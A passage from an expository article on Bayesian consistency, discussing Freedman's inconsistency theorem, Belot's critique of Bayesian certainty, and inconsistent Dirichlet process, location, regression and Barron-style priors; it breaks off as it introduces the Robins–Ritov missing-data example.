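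1. Start with any truth and any prior. Alter the truth very slightly, so that every face is possible.
2. Replace the prior with a close approximation that has finitely many hypotheses, each lacking some face. Then add one hypothesis Q that allows every face, with a minute weight. In the weak sense, all these changes can be as small as we like.
3. Once all the missing faces have come up, the posterior puts probability 1 on Q. So pairs that end up at Q lie arbitrarily close to every pair.
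4. After any fixed number of rolls, the posterior depends continuously on the prior. All pairs close enough to the altered one therefore also have nearly all their expected posterior mass near Q at that moment.
5. The pairs that come this close to Q at some point after the nth roll thus form a set that is both open and dense. Repeat the argument for every n, for ever stricter standards of closeness and for a list of Qs that comes near every distribution. The pairs that belong to all of these sets are typical, and their posteriors visit every neighbourhood infinitely often.

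Belot (2013) points out in *Bayesian Orgulity* that, as a consequence, a typical prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of every distribution but is consistent only at a meagre set of truths. If the die has finitely many faces, such a prior is consistent everywhere.

### How much the theorem proves

Some Bayesians objected that only someone who already knew the truth could have constructed Freedman's 1963 prior. The simplified version above has this weakness because each $P_m$ is a copy of P, but the priors in the 1965 proof avoid it. If a prior contains only Q and a finite list of hypotheses that each rule out some face, the posterior ends up at Q under every truth that allows all faces. Diaconis and Freedman report another reaction, that nobody would ever use a prior like that. They answered it with inconsistent priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. *A Simple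 Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) also rejects the belief that inconsistency occurs only in contrived cases.

The word "typical" is more open to criticism, because a meagre set, which topologists treat as negligible, can have probability 1. If we list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and centre an open interval of length $\varepsilon/2^k$ on the kth, the intervals have a total length of at most ε. Their union is an open set that comes arbitrarily close to every point between 0 and 1, so the set they leave uncovered is nowhere dense and has a length of at least 1 − ε. The union of the uncovered sets for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is meagre but has length 1, so a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 falls in it with probability 1.

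*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) accordingly calls Freedman's sense of rarity very weak. Belot defends it, arguing that spaces of hypotheses and priors usually have a notion of convergence but no natural measure of size. That is a fair reason to use topology, but the theorem still doesn't give the probability that a given statistician's prior will fail. It does show that a prior with full weak support is not normally safe.

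Safe priors still exist, and Freedman's own remedy was a family called tail-free priors. In the simplest kind, let $S_1$ be the chance of a 1, $S_2$ the chance of a 2 given that the roll is not a 1, and so on, and make these quantities independent. Learning $S_2$ is then the same as learning a coin's chance of heads, where the tosses are the rolls other than 1 and the heads are the 2s. The prior is consistent at every truth if each $S_i$ has positive probability of falling in any interval within $[0,1]$ and the expected values of the $S_i$ have an infinite sum, which ensures that the face probabilities add up to 1. A uniform distribution for each $S_i$ meets both conditions. Under such a prior, a high roll can't undo the evidence from earlier rolls about low faces. In the earlier example, a single 19 rules out $P_{18}$, even though $P_{18}$ was nearly right about faces 1 to 18.

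A statistician may also choose almost any prior for the first N faces and add independent cuts only after that. Every prior therefore has both consistent and inconsistent priors arbitrarily close to it.

Diaconis and Freedman also asked at which truths a given prior is consistent. For priors that a computer can calculate, Huttegger and colleagues prove a computable version of consistency at every truth that is "Schnorr random" relative to the prior. Roughly, such a truth passes every computable test for being a typical draw from the prior. They also prove that, arbitrarily close to any pair of a truth and a prior, there is a computable truth and a computable prior that is inconsistent at it. The computable truths include the geometric distributions and almost any other distribution that a scientist would write as a formula, so a prior can be inconsistent even at a simple truth. By Doob's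 theorem, though, a prior is consistent at every truth to which it gives positive probability.

Statisticians still disagree about what Freedman's 1965 theorem implies. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, considered it not yet adequately answered and concluded that, in high-dimensional models, people must choose between expressing their beliefs and having guarantees about error frequencies. Kleijn thinks the theorem shows only that a condition on the prior is missing, and notes that Schwartz had already found one when the theorem appeared. Kleijn's reading seems right for a statistician who is free to choose the prior, but it is less helpful to someone whose prior is already fixed and who can't check the condition without knowing the true distribution.

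### When two people's opinions merge

A Bayesian can also reply that, by Doob's theorem, the truths at which the posterior is inconsistent have prior probability zero. But Diaconis and Freedman point out that a set that is negligible under one prior may be large under another.

Such differences between priors also affect whether people who see the same data end up agreeing. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events have probability zero, each can be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will merge in a strong sense. In infinite-dimensional problems, people often disagree about which events these are. Two priors can each give probability 1 to a set of distributions that the other gives probability 0, which Diaconis and Freedman say is usual with Dirichlet priors. Their own theorem still applies in such cases, but under it everyone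 else can count on weak merging with a person's forecasts only if that person's prior is consistent everywhere.

In the die example, suppose that a second person is certain of P, and so always gives a 1 a 25% chance. This person is certain that the first, after seeing the same rolls, will end up giving it 75%. The second person could be less opinionated and still be certain that the first will miss the truth. Belot cites a result that typical priors give any particular meagre set probability zero. A typical prior is consistent only at a meagre set of truths, so people with typical priors of their own are certain that its owner won't find the truth, even though the owner is certain of finding it.

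Diaconis and Freedman recommend a "what if" method for catching such priors, in which a statistician invents some data, computes the posterior and checks whether it matches what they would believe after seeing that data. They find that small changes to the prior affect the posterior most when some hypothesis makes the data far more probable than the prior as a whole does. For example, after 100 typical rolls of the die, moving $2^{-100}$ of the prior mass to P would make P about $2^{218}$ times as probable as Q.

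One could instead add new hypotheses only when the data suggest them. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that an earlier proposal of this kind loses the guarantee that forecasts will merge with those of the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of this guarantee.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot criticizes the philosophical claim that being rational means having coherent probabilities and updating them by Bayes' theorem. In one of his problems, an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic. The agent is open-minded, meaning that whatever the data so far, some continuations would bring the probability of "periodic" to at least one half and others would bring it below one half. An adversary can then show a repeating pattern until the probability is high, break the pattern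 until it is low, and start again with a longer pattern.

For each k, the strings that make the agent change its mind at least k times form an open, dense set, so a topologically typical string makes it keep changing its mind forever. Yet the agent gives probability zero to this outcome, as the convergence theorems require. Belot considers such certainty arrogant. He rejects the reply that the troublesome strings are like far-fetched sceptical scenarios, since the data eventually refute every false hypothesis about which string is being observed. Forbidding open-minded priors would mean insisting that some finite run of digits could settle the question for good.

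*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), also by Belot, extends the criticism to forecasting. Each day a forecaster states the chance of snow. In the long run, the average forecast should match the share of snowy days, both among days with forecasts of at least 50% and among days with forecasts below 50%. A forecaster fails this test if it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Belot proves that every forecasting method fails the test on typical sequences of weather, yet every Bayesian forecaster is certain that they will pass. Unlike in Freedman's problem, where a better prior would help, no method would help here, Bayesian or not, so the objection to Bayesians can only be that they are certain of passing.

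According to *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025), Belot's critics largely accept open-mindedness and attack his other assumptions. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues question the topological standard, with good reason. The share of 1s in a topologically typical string swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so anyone who took typicality as a guide to what to expect would have to be certain that the share never converges.

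Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears if we consider convergence over large but finite amounts of data. An agent can be certain of success in the limit and still think it will quite likely be wrong after a million observations. This removes most of the practical worry, but the agent is still certain about the limit, which is what Belot objects to.

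Other replies change the probability theory. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. *Bayesian humility* (Elga 2015) and *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Nielsen and Stewart 2019) show that agents who drop this rule can admit that they might fail to converge to the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) finds that the agents these papers propose can approach certainty in a falsehood, and denies that this is modesty. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2015) proposes giving up precise probabilities instead. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) uses a nonstandard probability theory in which, for some hypotheses that finite evidence can never approximate, the probability that convergence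 fails is more than infinitesimal.

How far Belot's result reaches depends on the question the agent has to answer. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problem for which convergence is topologically typical, but proves that every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which it is not. Periodicity is hard because no finite run of digits can settle it, whereas the agent can find out whether the thousandth digit is a 1 by waiting for that digit.

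## Dirichlet and regression priors that converge to the wrong answer

Freedman designed his first inconsistent priors to fail, but statisticians have also run into inconsistency with priors they chose for ordinary reasons. Several of these priors involve the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over all probability distributions. An analyst who uses it supplies a prior guess H and a concentration α, which says how many observations the guess is worth. After n observations, the posterior mean is a weighted average, as it was for the coin:

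$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,H\;+\;\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\times\text{observed distribution}$$

If α is fixed, the weight on H tends to zero and the posterior is weakly consistent whatever the truth. But analysts seldom know how much to trust their guess, so it seems natural to put a prior on α too and estimate it from the data. Antonio Linero proves in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* that this can make the posterior inconsistent, depending on how fast the prior on α falls off at large values.

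### Why data without ties favour the prior guess

Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, even if H is smooth. All of its probability sits on a countable list of separate values, so anyone who samples from it will sooner or later get the same value twice. According to the model, after j observations the next one is a fresh draw from H with probability α/(α + j), and otherwise it repeats an earlier value. The chance that n observations are all different is therefore

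$$L_n(\alpha)=\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+j}.$$

Exact measurements of a continuous quantity never repeat. Under the model this is a remarkable coincidence unless α is very large.

| α | Chance that 100 observations are all different | Weight on the prior guess after 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $10^{-158}$ | 1% |
| 100 | about $2\times 10^{-17}$ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 99% |

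The data contain no other evidence about α. If no value repeats, the model treats the observations as independent draws from H whatever α is, so their values provide no information about α. The evidence for a large α, and hence for relying on H, is therefore just as strong when H is badly wrong.

An older example, which Linero credits to Thomas Ferguson and colleagues, is more extreme. It puts half of the prior probability on H itself and the other half on a Dirichlet process centred on H. If that process has α = 1, each new distinct observation counts in favour of H, and after n of them the odds are n! to 1. Ten distinct observations are enough to raise the probability of H to 99.99997%, even if they all fall in a region where H predicts few of them. Linero grants that this prior may look contrived. A prior on α looks much less contrived, and it can have the same effect.

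### The tail of the prior on α decides the outcome

The likelihood always rises with α, so only the prior can hold α back. To see where the two balance, write α = tn, so that t is the worth of the guess as a multiple of the sample size. The slope of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln L_n(\alpha)=\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{j}{\alpha(\alpha+j)}\;\longrightarrow\;\int_0^1\frac{x}{t(t+x)}\,dx=\frac1t-\ln\!\left(1+\frac1t\right).$$

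An exponential prior with rate c has a density proportional to $e^{-c\alpha}$, whose logarithm falls by c for each unit of α. The posterior for α therefore peaks where

$$\frac1t-\ln\!\left(1+\frac1t\right)=c.$$

The left side falls steadily from infinity to zero as t grows, so there is exactly one solution. Linero also proves that nearly all of the posterior for t concentrates around this solution. Because the solution is a fixed number, α grows in proportion to the sample size, and the weight on the guess, t/(1 + t), does not shrink to zero.

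For c = 1 the solution is t ≈ 0.466. The analyst initially expected the prior guess H to be worth one observation, but after a million observations its posterior weight is equivalent to about 466,000. The posterior converges to a blend of 68% truth and 32% prior guess, and more data doesn't change the proportions. If 10% of the true values lie below some threshold and H puts half of them there, the posterior concentrates on a share of 22.7%, even though the observed share converges to 10%.

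| Prior on α | Most probable α after n observations | Share of truth in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, c = 10 | 0.08n | 93% |
| Exponential, c = 1 | 0.47n | 68% |
| Exponential, c = 0.1 | 1.94n | 34% |
| Half-normal with scale σ | σ√n | 100% |
| Half-Cauchy | n²/4 | 0% |

Gamma priors behave like the exponential prior with the same rate. The half-Cauchy density falls only like 1/α², too slowly to offset the likelihood, so the posterior converges to the prior guess alone. The half-normal density falls fast enough to make the posterior consistent, but the prior guess loses weight slowly. With σ = 1 and 10,000 observations, its weight is still about 1%, which biases the estimate in the threshold example by 0.4 percentage points. The sampling error of the observed share is 0.3 points. Both shrink like 1/√n, so the bias remains larger at any sample size.

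Linero found this mistake while reviewing someone else's work. The analyst wanted to express ignorance about the weight of a prior guess in a more complicated problem with many groups. Each group had its own unknown distribution, and all of them shared one α and a guess H with adjustable parameters. Such a model is appealing because it estimates both what to pull the groups towards and how hard to pull, and because this works very well in the analogous model for normally distributed group means.

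A ceiling on α also restores consistency. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found that a countable mixture of Dirichlet priors for distributions on the integers can be inconsistent. Diaconis and Freedman report that such a mixture is consistent if the concentrations are bounded. A ceiling or a thin tail only limits the harm, though, and doesn't make the data more informative about α. Linero suggests choosing the α that best predicts held-out observations instead of putting a prior on it. Another remedy is to blur each draw from the Dirichlet process with a smooth kernel, which turns it into a density. Ties then no longer matter, and this source of inconsistency disappears.

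That remedy bears on a dispute about how worrying inconsistency is. Bariletto and Walker argue that in density estimation it is an artefact of pathological priors. They prove that, in a broad class of models, inconsistency occurs only if the posterior keeps concentrating on densities whose likelihood ratios against the truth are exponentially high. They show that this requires a prior that encodes implausibly precise information about the truth. Linero's example does not contradict this result, because draws from a Dirichlet process have no density. The weak support of a Dirichlet process can include every distribution, but its KL support never includes a continuous truth, so Schwartz's theorem does not guarantee consistency either.

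### Looking for the centre of a symmetric distribution

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location*, found inconsistency in an even more ordinary problem, estimating an unknown centre θ from observations $X_i=\theta+\varepsilon_i$. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, with a common distribution that is symmetric about zero but otherwise unknown. S. R. Dalal had suggested a Dirichlet process prior for this distribution, with each draw from the process averaged with its mirror image to make it symmetric. Diaconis and Freedman gave θ a standard normal prior. Their prior guess for the error distribution was the Cauchy, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails and has density proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$.

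Ties also matter here. In a symmetric discrete distribution, two errors tie if they have equal size and opposite sign, which happens only when θ is exactly halfway between two observations. For any other θ, all the errors differ in size, and the model treats them as independent draws from the prior guess. The posterior for θ therefore has two parts. One is the posterior from assuming exactly Cauchy errors, and the other puts probability on the midpoints between pairs of observations. Diaconis and Freedman show that the first part dominates for some true error distributions, in which case the flexible prior on the shape makes no difference.

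Under a Cauchy model, the posterior gathers where the average of $\ln(1+(X-\theta)^2)$ is smallest. Their sketch of the proof uses errors that are +a or −a with equal probability, as a stand-in for two narrow peaks. If the true centre is 0, the average is half the logarithm of

$$\left(1+(a-\theta)^2\right)\left(1+(a+\theta)^2\right)=\left(\theta^2-(a^2-1)\right)^2+4a^2.$$

If a is greater than 1, this is smallest at $\theta=\pm\sqrt{a^2-1}$, which is ±1.73 for a = 2. *The second coming of Cauchy* (Yao, 2019) gives the same formula. A Cauchy curve centred at 1.73 fits the observations at 2 closely, and its heavy tail limits how much the observations at −2 lower the likelihood. After 100 observations, half on each side, the Cauchy likelihood is about five billion times as high at 1.73 as at the true centre.

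Which of the two wrong values the posterior favors depends on chance. Each extra observation at 2, relative to the number at −2, multiplies the odds of +1.73 against −1.73 by about 14. In a sample of 10,000, one point typically has about 100 more observations than the other, so the posterior concentrates nearly all its mass near one wrong value. As the sample grows, the surplus changes sign infinitely often, and the posterior switches to the other wrong value each time.

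The theorem uses a smooth error density that has three peaks, the tallest at the true centre, and is zero outside a bounded interval. The posterior mean again ends up near one of two wrong values, each with probability about one half. By contrast, the sample mean and the sample median both converge to the true centre.

The inconsistency comes from heavy tails in the prior guess. With a normal guess, the posterior minimises the average squared distance from the data, which leads to the mean and so to the true centre. Diaconis and Freedman show that the estimate is consistent for every symmetric error density if the logarithm of the guess's density curves downward everywhere, as the normal's does. Every t-distribution fails for some error density. In the two-point sketch, a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom leads to $\pm\sqrt{a^2-\nu}$, so a lighter-tailed guess fails only when the peaks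 are further out. Even a Cauchy guess leads to the true centre if the error density has a single peak and falls away on both sides of it.

Some critics objected that the three-peaked density isn't in the prior's support, because the Dirichlet process only produces discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman answer that it is in the weak support. They add that a Dirichlet process gives probability zero to any particular distribution, so after the fact one can always find some property that distinguishes a troublesome truth from the draws. This seems a fair reply, but discreteness also lets the Cauchy guess dominate the likelihood, and a statistician can choose a prior without it. Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi (1999), in *Consistent semiparametric Bayesian inference about a location parameter*, returned to the problem and framed it as inference about the centre of a symmetric density.

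Yao had used nearly the same example to make the opposite point. If the data form two clusters, a normal model puts its centre between them, where there are no data, and Yao counts that as the failure. The right behaviour depends on what θ is meant to represent. Diaconis and Freedman define θ as the centre of symmetry, and by that definition the Cauchy posterior is wrong.

### Regression with a parameter for every patient

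In regression, the danger comes from theories with so many parameters that the data can hardly test them. In the earlier example, an unlimited list of yes-or-no symptoms determines a patient's chance of recovery. Under theory k, only the first k symptoms matter. This theory has $2^k$ recovery chances, one for each pattern of those symptoms, and the prior makes them independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Theory k has prior weight $w_k$. The data come from $2^m$ patients, one for each pattern of the first m symptoms.

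In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), Diaconis and Freedman recount their earlier finding that this prior is consistent at every recovery function except possibly one, where everyone's chance of recovery is exactly one half, whatever their symptoms. Theory 0 is true in that case, but the posterior may still shift away from it.

Suppose there are $2^{20}$ patients, about a million, and half of them recover. Theory 0 has one unknown recovery chance for all patients and spreads its probability over all the possible values. Theory 20 and every theory beyond it have a separate chance for each patient. Each of these chances is uniformly distributed and so averages 50%, which means these theories forecast 50% for each patient. That forecast happens to be exactly right, and the data are about 817 times as probable under these theories as under theory 0.

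The prior weights then determine which theories the posterior favours. If $w_k = 1/(k+1)^2$, the theories from 20 upwards have a combined prior weight of about one twentieth of theory 0's, but together they end up about 40 times as probable as theory 0. With $w_k = 2^{-k}$, theory 0 ends up about 640 times as probable as those theories combined. As m grows, the first prior becomes inconsistent and the second remains consistent. The inconsistency also affects forecasts. Under the complex theories, someone with exactly the same symptoms as a patient who recovered has a two-thirds chance of recovery, and someone who matches a patient who did not recover has a one-third chance.

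Diaconis and Freedman trace the problem to yes-or-no data, where a mixture of coins with different biases is just another coin, whereas a mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 and different means is not a normal distribution with variance 1. So they repeated the analysis with a normally distributed response, such as a blood-pressure reading, and gave each theory's parameters independent standard normal priors. If every true mean is zero, a theory with a parameter for each patient now gives a predictive variance of 2 instead of 1, which lowers its expected log likelihood by about 0.1 nats per patient. With a million patients, no choice of prior weights can offset this loss. They prove that this prior is consistent at every regression function whose square has a finite average. If only the first k symptoms matter and theory k has positive weight, the posterior probability that no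 later symptom matters also converges to 1.

Flat components reverse the result. A flat prior has the same density at every number on the line, so its total mass is infinite, and analysts often choose one in order to stay neutral. Suppose each parameter is the mean for r patients. With flat priors of height 1, and leaving aside how well the theory fits the true function, each parameter multiplies the probability density of the data by about

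$$\sqrt{\frac{2\pi e}{r}}.$$

Since 2πe is about 17.1, extra parameters raise the density whenever 16 or fewer patients share each one. In a theory with one parameter per patient, the density rises by a factor of 4.13 for every patient. The posterior therefore concentrates on theories with at most 16 observations per parameter, which is too few to estimate the parameters accurately, however many patients there are. Diaconis and Freedman prove that the posterior is inconsistent at every regression function if the weights are $1/k^2$, $2^{-k}$ or even $1/k!$. To prevent this, the combined weight of all theories from k upwards has to fall faster than $4.13^{-2^k}$, which for k = 10 is about $10^{-631}$, much smaller than anyone would choose based on what they believe about symptoms.

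Proper priors on functions of an ordinary numerical input do much better. Coram and Lalley (2006), in *Consistency of Bayes Estimators of a Binary Regression Function*, consider yes-or-no labels whose probability depends on a number between 0 and 1. Their prior draws a random step function by picking the number of jumps, then placing the jumps uniformly at random and giving each step a uniformly distributed height. They prove that the posterior is consistent at every true function except possibly the constant one half, even though the jumps can fall wherever they best separate the yeses from the noes, which seems to make overfitting a greater threat than with fixed patterns of symptoms. When the true function is the constant one half, the labels are pure noise, and Coram and Lalley leave open whether the posterior is consistent in that case.

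Coram and Lalley's theorem holds however slowly the prior probability of many jumps falls, as long as the prior sets no upper limit on the number of jumps. The general theorems are far more demanding, and Coram and Lalley note that even Walker's condition seems to require this probability to fall exponentially. They avoid this requirement by calculating directly how well functions with many jumps predict the labels. When the true function is not the constant one half, the posterior probability that the number of jumps exceeds any fixed fraction of the sample size shrinks exponentially. Their preliminary analysis suggests that a prior with a fairly long tail speeds up the learning of smooth functions, so a tail short enough for the general theorems could slow it down.

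Consistency here means that the average error over all inputs tends to zero. This justifies forecasts for new people drawn at random, but not for a group who all have the input 0.47, because the posterior could stay wrong near that point without affecting the average much.

The remaining exception is the constant one half. Giving it positive prior probability would make the posterior consistent there, by Doob's theorem, but *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* warns that this could destroy consistency at other functions. Freedman and Diaconis had shown that, on the integers, mixing a single extra distribution into a tail-free prior can make it inconsistent.

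## Barron's counterexample: right predictions from wrong densities

KL support guarantees weak consistency, but a density can be weakly close to the truth and still have a very different shape, as in the cosine wave example. In 1988 Andrew Barron constructed a prior whose posterior concentrates on such densities. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) published the example in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*.

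### A prior in two halves

The observations are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true density is uniform. Half of the prior probability goes to a family of smooth densities,

$$f_\theta(x)=\exp\left(-\theta+\sqrt{2\theta}\,\Phi^{-1}(x)\right),\qquad 0\le\theta\le 1,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The uniform density is the case θ = 0, and a larger θ shifts probability towards the right end of the interval. The KL divergence of $f_\theta$ from the truth is exactly θ. Barron made the prior density of θ proportional to $e^{-1/\theta}$. This is positive for every θ above zero, so the truth lies in the KL support, but it falls extremely fast near zero. All the densities within 0.01 nats of the truth have a combined prior probability of about $10^{-47}$.

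The other half of the prior goes to step densities. Each one divides the interval into 2N² equal cells, for some positive whole number N, and equals 2 on N² of the cells and 0 on the rest. There are 70 such densities for N = 2 and about $9\times10^{58}$ for N = 10. Those with the same N have equal prior probabilities, which add up to about 0.304/N². Every step density is at Hellinger distance 0.77 and infinite KL divergence from the true density, which is uniform.

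### Why the wrong half wins

A single observation in an empty cell refutes a step density. If all n observations fall in its chosen cells, its likelihood is $2^n$ times that of the true density. Each observation in a new cell eliminates about half of the remaining step densities, so a share of roughly $2^{-n}$ survives, and the two factors nearly cancel. For a given N of at least n, the average likelihood ratio of the step densities against the truth is at least

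$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{2N^2-2i}{2N^2-i}\;\approx\;e^{-n^2/(4N^2)}.$$

This is 0.78 when N = n and approaches 1 as N grows. Multiplying by the prior probabilities and summing over all N from n upwards shows that the step densities contribute at least about 0.28/n to the denominator of Bayes' theorem, for any sample.

For the smooth densities, let Z be the sum of the $\Phi^{-1}(X_i)$ divided by √n. Under the true distribution, Z has a standard normal distribution. The likelihood ratio times the prior density is then proportional to

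$$\exp\left(-n\theta+\sqrt{2n\theta}\,Z-\frac1\theta\right).$$

If Z is zero or negative, the exponent is at most −2√n, because nθ + 1/θ is smallest at θ = 1/√n. Densities with a smaller θ have too little prior probability, and those with a larger θ fit too badly.

| Observations | Contribution of step densities, at least | Contribution of smooth densities if Z ≤ 0, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3\times10^{-3}$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ |
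| 1,000 | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-27}$ |
| 10,000 | $3\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-87}$ |

With probability 1, Z is negative at infinitely many sample sizes, so Barron and colleagues conclude that the posterior probability of the step densities comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. A slightly looser bound also covers positive Z. The exponent is at most Z² − √(2n), and Z² grows much more slowly than √n, so the posterior probability of the step densities in fact tends to 1.

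The densities near the truth lose weight like $e^{-2\sqrt n}$, which is slower than exponential decay, as KL support guarantees. But the step densities lose weight even more slowly, like $1/n$. As with the cosine waves, no test can separate the uniform density from all the step densities at once.

The usual remedy is a prior that gives very little probability to densities outside a set of limited complexity. It would work here if the combined probability for each N fell like $e^{-N^2}$ rather than 1/N². *Bayesian Consistency with the Supremum Metric* (2022) instead requires that smoothing a density not change it too much. Step densities with many cells violate this condition because smoothing makes most of them nearly flat.

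### Accurate forecasts from false densities

For any N, each cell belongs to the chosen half in half of the step densities, so their prior average is exactly uniform. The data hardly change this average. With N = 10,000 there are 200 million cells, and 10,000 observations can identify at most 10,000 of them as belonging to the chosen half. The average of the surviving densities is 2 on those cells, which cover one part in 20,000 of the interval, and 0.99995 everywhere else. Its Hellinger distance from the uniform density is about 0.003, although each density in the average is 0.77 from uniform.

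The predictive bound leads to the same conclusion for the posterior as a whole. Since the step densities contribute at least 0.28/n, the total log loss of the forecasts after 10,000 observations exceeds that of someone who knows the true density by at most about 10.5 nats.

The individual hypotheses do much worse. The next observation has about a 50% chance of refuting any given survivor, and ten more observations typically eliminate all but one in a thousand. The posterior keeps moving to other step densities that happen to fit the enlarged sample. Even so, a typical survivor with N = 10,000 gives the interval from 0 to 0.1 a probability within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 10%, as weak consistency requires.

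The failure matters most when one picks a single hypothesis instead of averaging. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, gives a simpler version for the minimum description length method, which selects the hypothesis with the largest product of prior and likelihood. The true distribution is uniform over a very large number of outcomes and has prior probability 1/4. The other 3/4 is divided equally among $2^n$ distributions, where $n$ is the sample size, each uniform on a random half of the outcomes. If one of these halves contains the whole sample, the product for its distribution is three times that for the true one. Zhang shows that the method selects a wrong distribution at least 39% of the time, however large $n$ is. This doesn't conflict with Doob's theorem, because the set of hypotheses changes with $n$.

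Zhang also proves that raising the likelihood to a power slightly below 1, which amounts to penalising complex hypotheses slightly more heavily, restores convergence in Hellinger distance. In Barron's example, a power of 0.9 reduces a surviving step density's advantage from $2^n$ to $2^{0.9n}$, too little to make up for the small share of survivors. After 10,000 observations, the step densities would contribute less than $10^{-300}$ and the smooth densities typically about $10^{-85}$.

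### How much the prior has to know

Bariletto and Walker describe Barron's example as the only known failure of Hellinger consistency under KL support. They show that its prior is inconsistent only at the uniform density. If the truth is one of the step densities, it has positive prior probability, so Doob's theorem applies. If the truth is any other smooth density in the family, it rises above 2 near the right end of the interval. No step density does, so none can come weakly close to the truth, and weak consistency excludes them all.

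In finite samples the problem extends beyond that one density. Suppose the truth is $f_\theta$ with θ = 0.01, which rises from about 0.75 to 1.31 over the middle 95% of the interval. The step densities still average to a uniform predictive distribution, whose expected log loss is only 0.01 nats per observation higher than that of the truth. The smooth densities close to the truth have so little prior probability that it takes several thousand observations for their posterior probability to exceed that of the step densities. With θ = 0.001 it takes several hundred thousand.

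Bariletto and Walker's main theorem describes the balance between prior and likelihood that let the step densities outweigh the densities near the truth. If the posterior keeps substantial probability on densities whose likelihood ratio against the truth is about $e^{\gamma n}$, for some γ > 0, then at infinitely many sample sizes the prior probability of those densities must be about $e^{-\gamma n}$. A much larger prior probability would make the average likelihood ratio exponentially large, which almost never happens with data from the truth. If it were much smaller, these densities would contribute exponentially little to the posterior's denominator, and under KL support the densities near the truth would outweigh them. In Barron's example γ is ln 2.

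Bariletto and Walker argue that nobody could arrange this balance without knowing the true density, because the likelihood ratio depends on it. They add that ordinary priors with full support would need carefully placed point masses on oscillating densities to achieve it. The cosine-wave model seems to support them, since its posterior is consistent at the uniform density under very mild conditions on the prior's tail. They conjecture that no reasonable prior on the frequency makes the waves average out to a uniform density.

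Under their theorem, inconsistency requires this balance, but the theorem covers only models with bounded likelihood ratios, where for some β the posterior eventually gives almost no probability to densities with ratios above $e^{\beta n}$. Barron's example meets this condition, but some mixtures of normal densities may not, because a very narrow component can make the density at an observation arbitrarily high. Bariletto and Walker reply that Barron's example shows inconsistency doesn't depend on unbounded ratios. That is true, but the example doesn't rule out that unbounded ratios cause inconsistency in other models. Other methods cover some models with unbounded ratios, and *Bayesian Consistency with the Supremum Metric* applies its smoothing condition to widely used infinite mixtures of normals.

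The claim that the balance requires knowledge of the truth seems too strong even for bounded models. Diaconis and Freedman's regression prior is a counterexample. In this prior, theory k gives each pattern of the first k symptoms its own chance of recovery. Suppose that everyone's true chance of recovery is one half, that patients arrive at random, and that each patient's symptoms and outcome form one observation. The truth is in the KL support, because theory 0 gives positive probability to chances near one half. The likelihood ratio is at most 2 per patient, so the model is bounded.

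With a million patients, half of whom recover, the theories that use at least 50 symptoms almost certainly put every patient in a separate group. If theory k has weight 1/(k+1)², these theories together end up about 16 times as probable as theory 0, and the ratio grows without limit as the number of patients increases. The posterior therefore moves to functions whose recovery chances vary widely between patients, while its forecast for a new patient stays close to the correct value of one half.

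This is the same failure as Barron's, but it comes from uniform priors with no point masses. The balance that Bariletto and Walker describe holds here with γ = ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. It requires only a prior that treats recovery and non-recovery symmetrically and a truth that happens to lie at the centre of that symmetry, so the prior does not have to be designed with knowledge of the truth.

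A similar failure occurs with sequential data. Csiszár and Shields (1999), in *Consistency of the BIC order estimator*, study Markov chains of order k, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the previous k symbols. They use a standard prior for these probabilities and prior weights proportional to 1/k² for the order. If all symbols are equally likely whatever came before, the true order is 0, but the Bayesian estimate of the order tends to infinity. When k is so large that no run of k symbols has occurred twice, there are no data on what follows the current run, so every forecast is uniform, which is exactly right. Under the order-0 model, the symbol frequencies must be estimated from the data, which lowers the likelihood. The Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation to the exact Bayesian calculation, gives the correct order because it penalises high orders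 more heavily.

Patternless data are a special case, but scientists often have to consider whether their data are just noise. Outside that case, these failures disappear as the amount of data grows without bound. If every patient's chance of recovery were 51%, the complex theories would lose about 0.0002 nats per patient by forecasting 50%, and after a million patients they would be about 200 nats behind.

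It therefore seems fair to call inconsistency a curiosity in density estimation when the truth is in the KL support and the forecasts are what matters. The label does not fit problems where a statistician wants to know which hypothesis is true and patternless data are a real possibility. It also does not fit priors whose KL support excludes the truth, because the forecasts can then be wrong too, as they are under some of the Dirichlet process priors in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*.

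## A simple average that a Bayesian posterior can miss

In the regression example, the posterior moved to the wrong functions but still gave correct forecasts for a new patient. In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published a missing-data problem in which the posterior can get even a simple average wrong, although a one-line formula estimates it well.

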